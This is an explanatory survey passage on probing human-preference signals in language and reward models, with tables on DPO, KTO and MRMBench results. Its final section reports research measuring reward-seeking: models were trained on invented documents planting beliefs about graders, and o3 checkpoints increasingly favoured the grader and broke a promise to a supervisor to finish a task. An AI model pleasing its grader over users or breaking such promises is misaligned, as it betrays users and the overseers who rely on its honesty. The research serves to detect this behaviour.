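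Flaws in a test can inflate probing results, as happened in Kirin's (2026) *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*. The first version of the paper reported that a small network reading the activations of Ouro-2.6B picked the preferred HH-RLHF answer 95.2% of the time, and that a linear probe did so 84.5% of the time. The test always presented the preferred answer first, and the network had learned to favour the first answer. When the order was reversed, its accuracy fell to 19.2%. The linear probe's test examples came from the same pairs used to train it. After corrections, the network scored 64.7% and the linear probe 61.5%, both well above the 51.8% for always choosing the longer answer.

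Kirin also compared three versions of the model under an earlier protocol that gave lower scores overall. The probe reached 55.5% on the base model and 56.5% and 57.0% on two further-trained versions. Only the 1.5-point difference between the base model and the highest-scoring version was distinguishable from zero.

Tuning can make preferences harder to detect inside a model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with six methods. Probes separated preferred from rejected answers better after KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and after GRPO, which compares each sampled answer's reward with its group's average. PPO and SimPO made little difference. DPO and ORPO, which combines imitation with a preference term, made separation worse in two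 of the three models. The "base" models were already instruction-tuned, so these are effects of additional tuning.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe separation, compared with the starting model | Score on MT-Bench (quality of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 6.33 |
| KTO | Better | 6.31 |
| DPO | Worse | 6.45 |
| ORPO | Worse | 2.12 |

DPO made the preference harder to read from the activations, but the model's answers scored slightly higher. KTO had the opposite effect on both. The DPO loss doesn't reward a model for keeping the preference label readable at an answer's last token, where the probe is applied, so a drop in readability there doesn't mean that the model failed to learn the preference.

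Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders, autoencoders trained on two models at once, to see how tuning had changed a model's features. After DPO, many features shared with the starting model pointed in new directions, while after ORPO many had become weaker. The researchers didn't alter the features to see whether behaviour changed, so they present these findings as a diagnosis, not proof of cause.

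### Probing reward models for separate qualities

A probe trained on overall preference labels can't show which qualities a model has learned. Le and colleagues probed reward models trained on a smaller model's labels, and their ANCHOR method raised probe accuracy by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.9 on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. However, they note that the probe doesn't separate factors such as refusal and verbosity.

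MRMBench, which Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Probing Preference Representations*, tests six qualities one at a time. For each quality, the researchers freeze a reward model and train a classifier on its last-layer activations, using answers that people have rated for that quality. The ratings come from PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness and HelpSteer for the rest. These are the accuracies on the easier, two-way version for two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

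| Quality | Baseline reward model | GPM-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% |

The paper concludes that training on preference data puts human preferences into a reward model's activations. But its text describes the baselines as reward models that had also been trained on preference data. The paper therefore compares models with different amounts or kinds of preference training, and again there is no untuned model for comparison.

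Some scores may also reflect guessing. Five different reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity. Identical scores like these would result if the classifiers gave every answer the more common label. The researchers say they balanced the labels, but the published results don't include the score for always choosing the most common label. On the three-way version, two models scored 17.9% on coherence, where random guessing would give 33%.

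MRMBench did predict how well tuned policies performed. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 pairs and used each to tune the same language model with PPO. For every quality, the probe's accuracy correlated with the policy's win rate at above 0.8. More training data probably improved both, and would have raised ordinary reward accuracy too, so it isn't clear that probing adds anything to that simpler measure.

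They also used the activations during tuning. For each quality, they grouped the activations of rated answers into clusters and ignored the reward for any new answer that lay far from every cluster. This raised the policy's win rate from about 57% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number of answers at random gave 54.3%. A reward model's activations can therefore help identify unreliable rewards, even if the probes don't establish what the model has learned.

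### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Probes look for information inside a model, while a behavioural test can check what the model acts on. A model that serves users and one that pleases its grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models false beliefs under which pleasing the grader conflicted with serving users.

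The researchers, from the testing group Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. The second copy's documents reverse this. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how a model behaves, so the copies can't simply imitate an example. If *R* is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

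$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}\,R(\text{grader prefers it, users don't}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(\text{users prefer it, grader doesn't})$$

where logit *R* is ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Both preferences have to change together because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either, since models sometimes recognize the test and choose the answer they think will look good.

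Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the developer's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training.

They then tested four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed much less.

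Another experiment looked at honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
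| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

After learning that leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. It almost stopped doing so after learning that the grader wanted honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues wrote the preferences into the documents themselves instead of using human preference labels, so their experiment can't show whether any policy recovered its annotators' ordering. The results also come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The experiment does offer a way to test a policy tuned on human feedback, by contrasting beliefs about what the reward model scores highly with beliefs about what users want. A small gap would be harder to interpret than a large one, because models often failed to recall the planted beliefs during more complex tasks,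 and the method needed many rounds of adjustment before it worked reliably.
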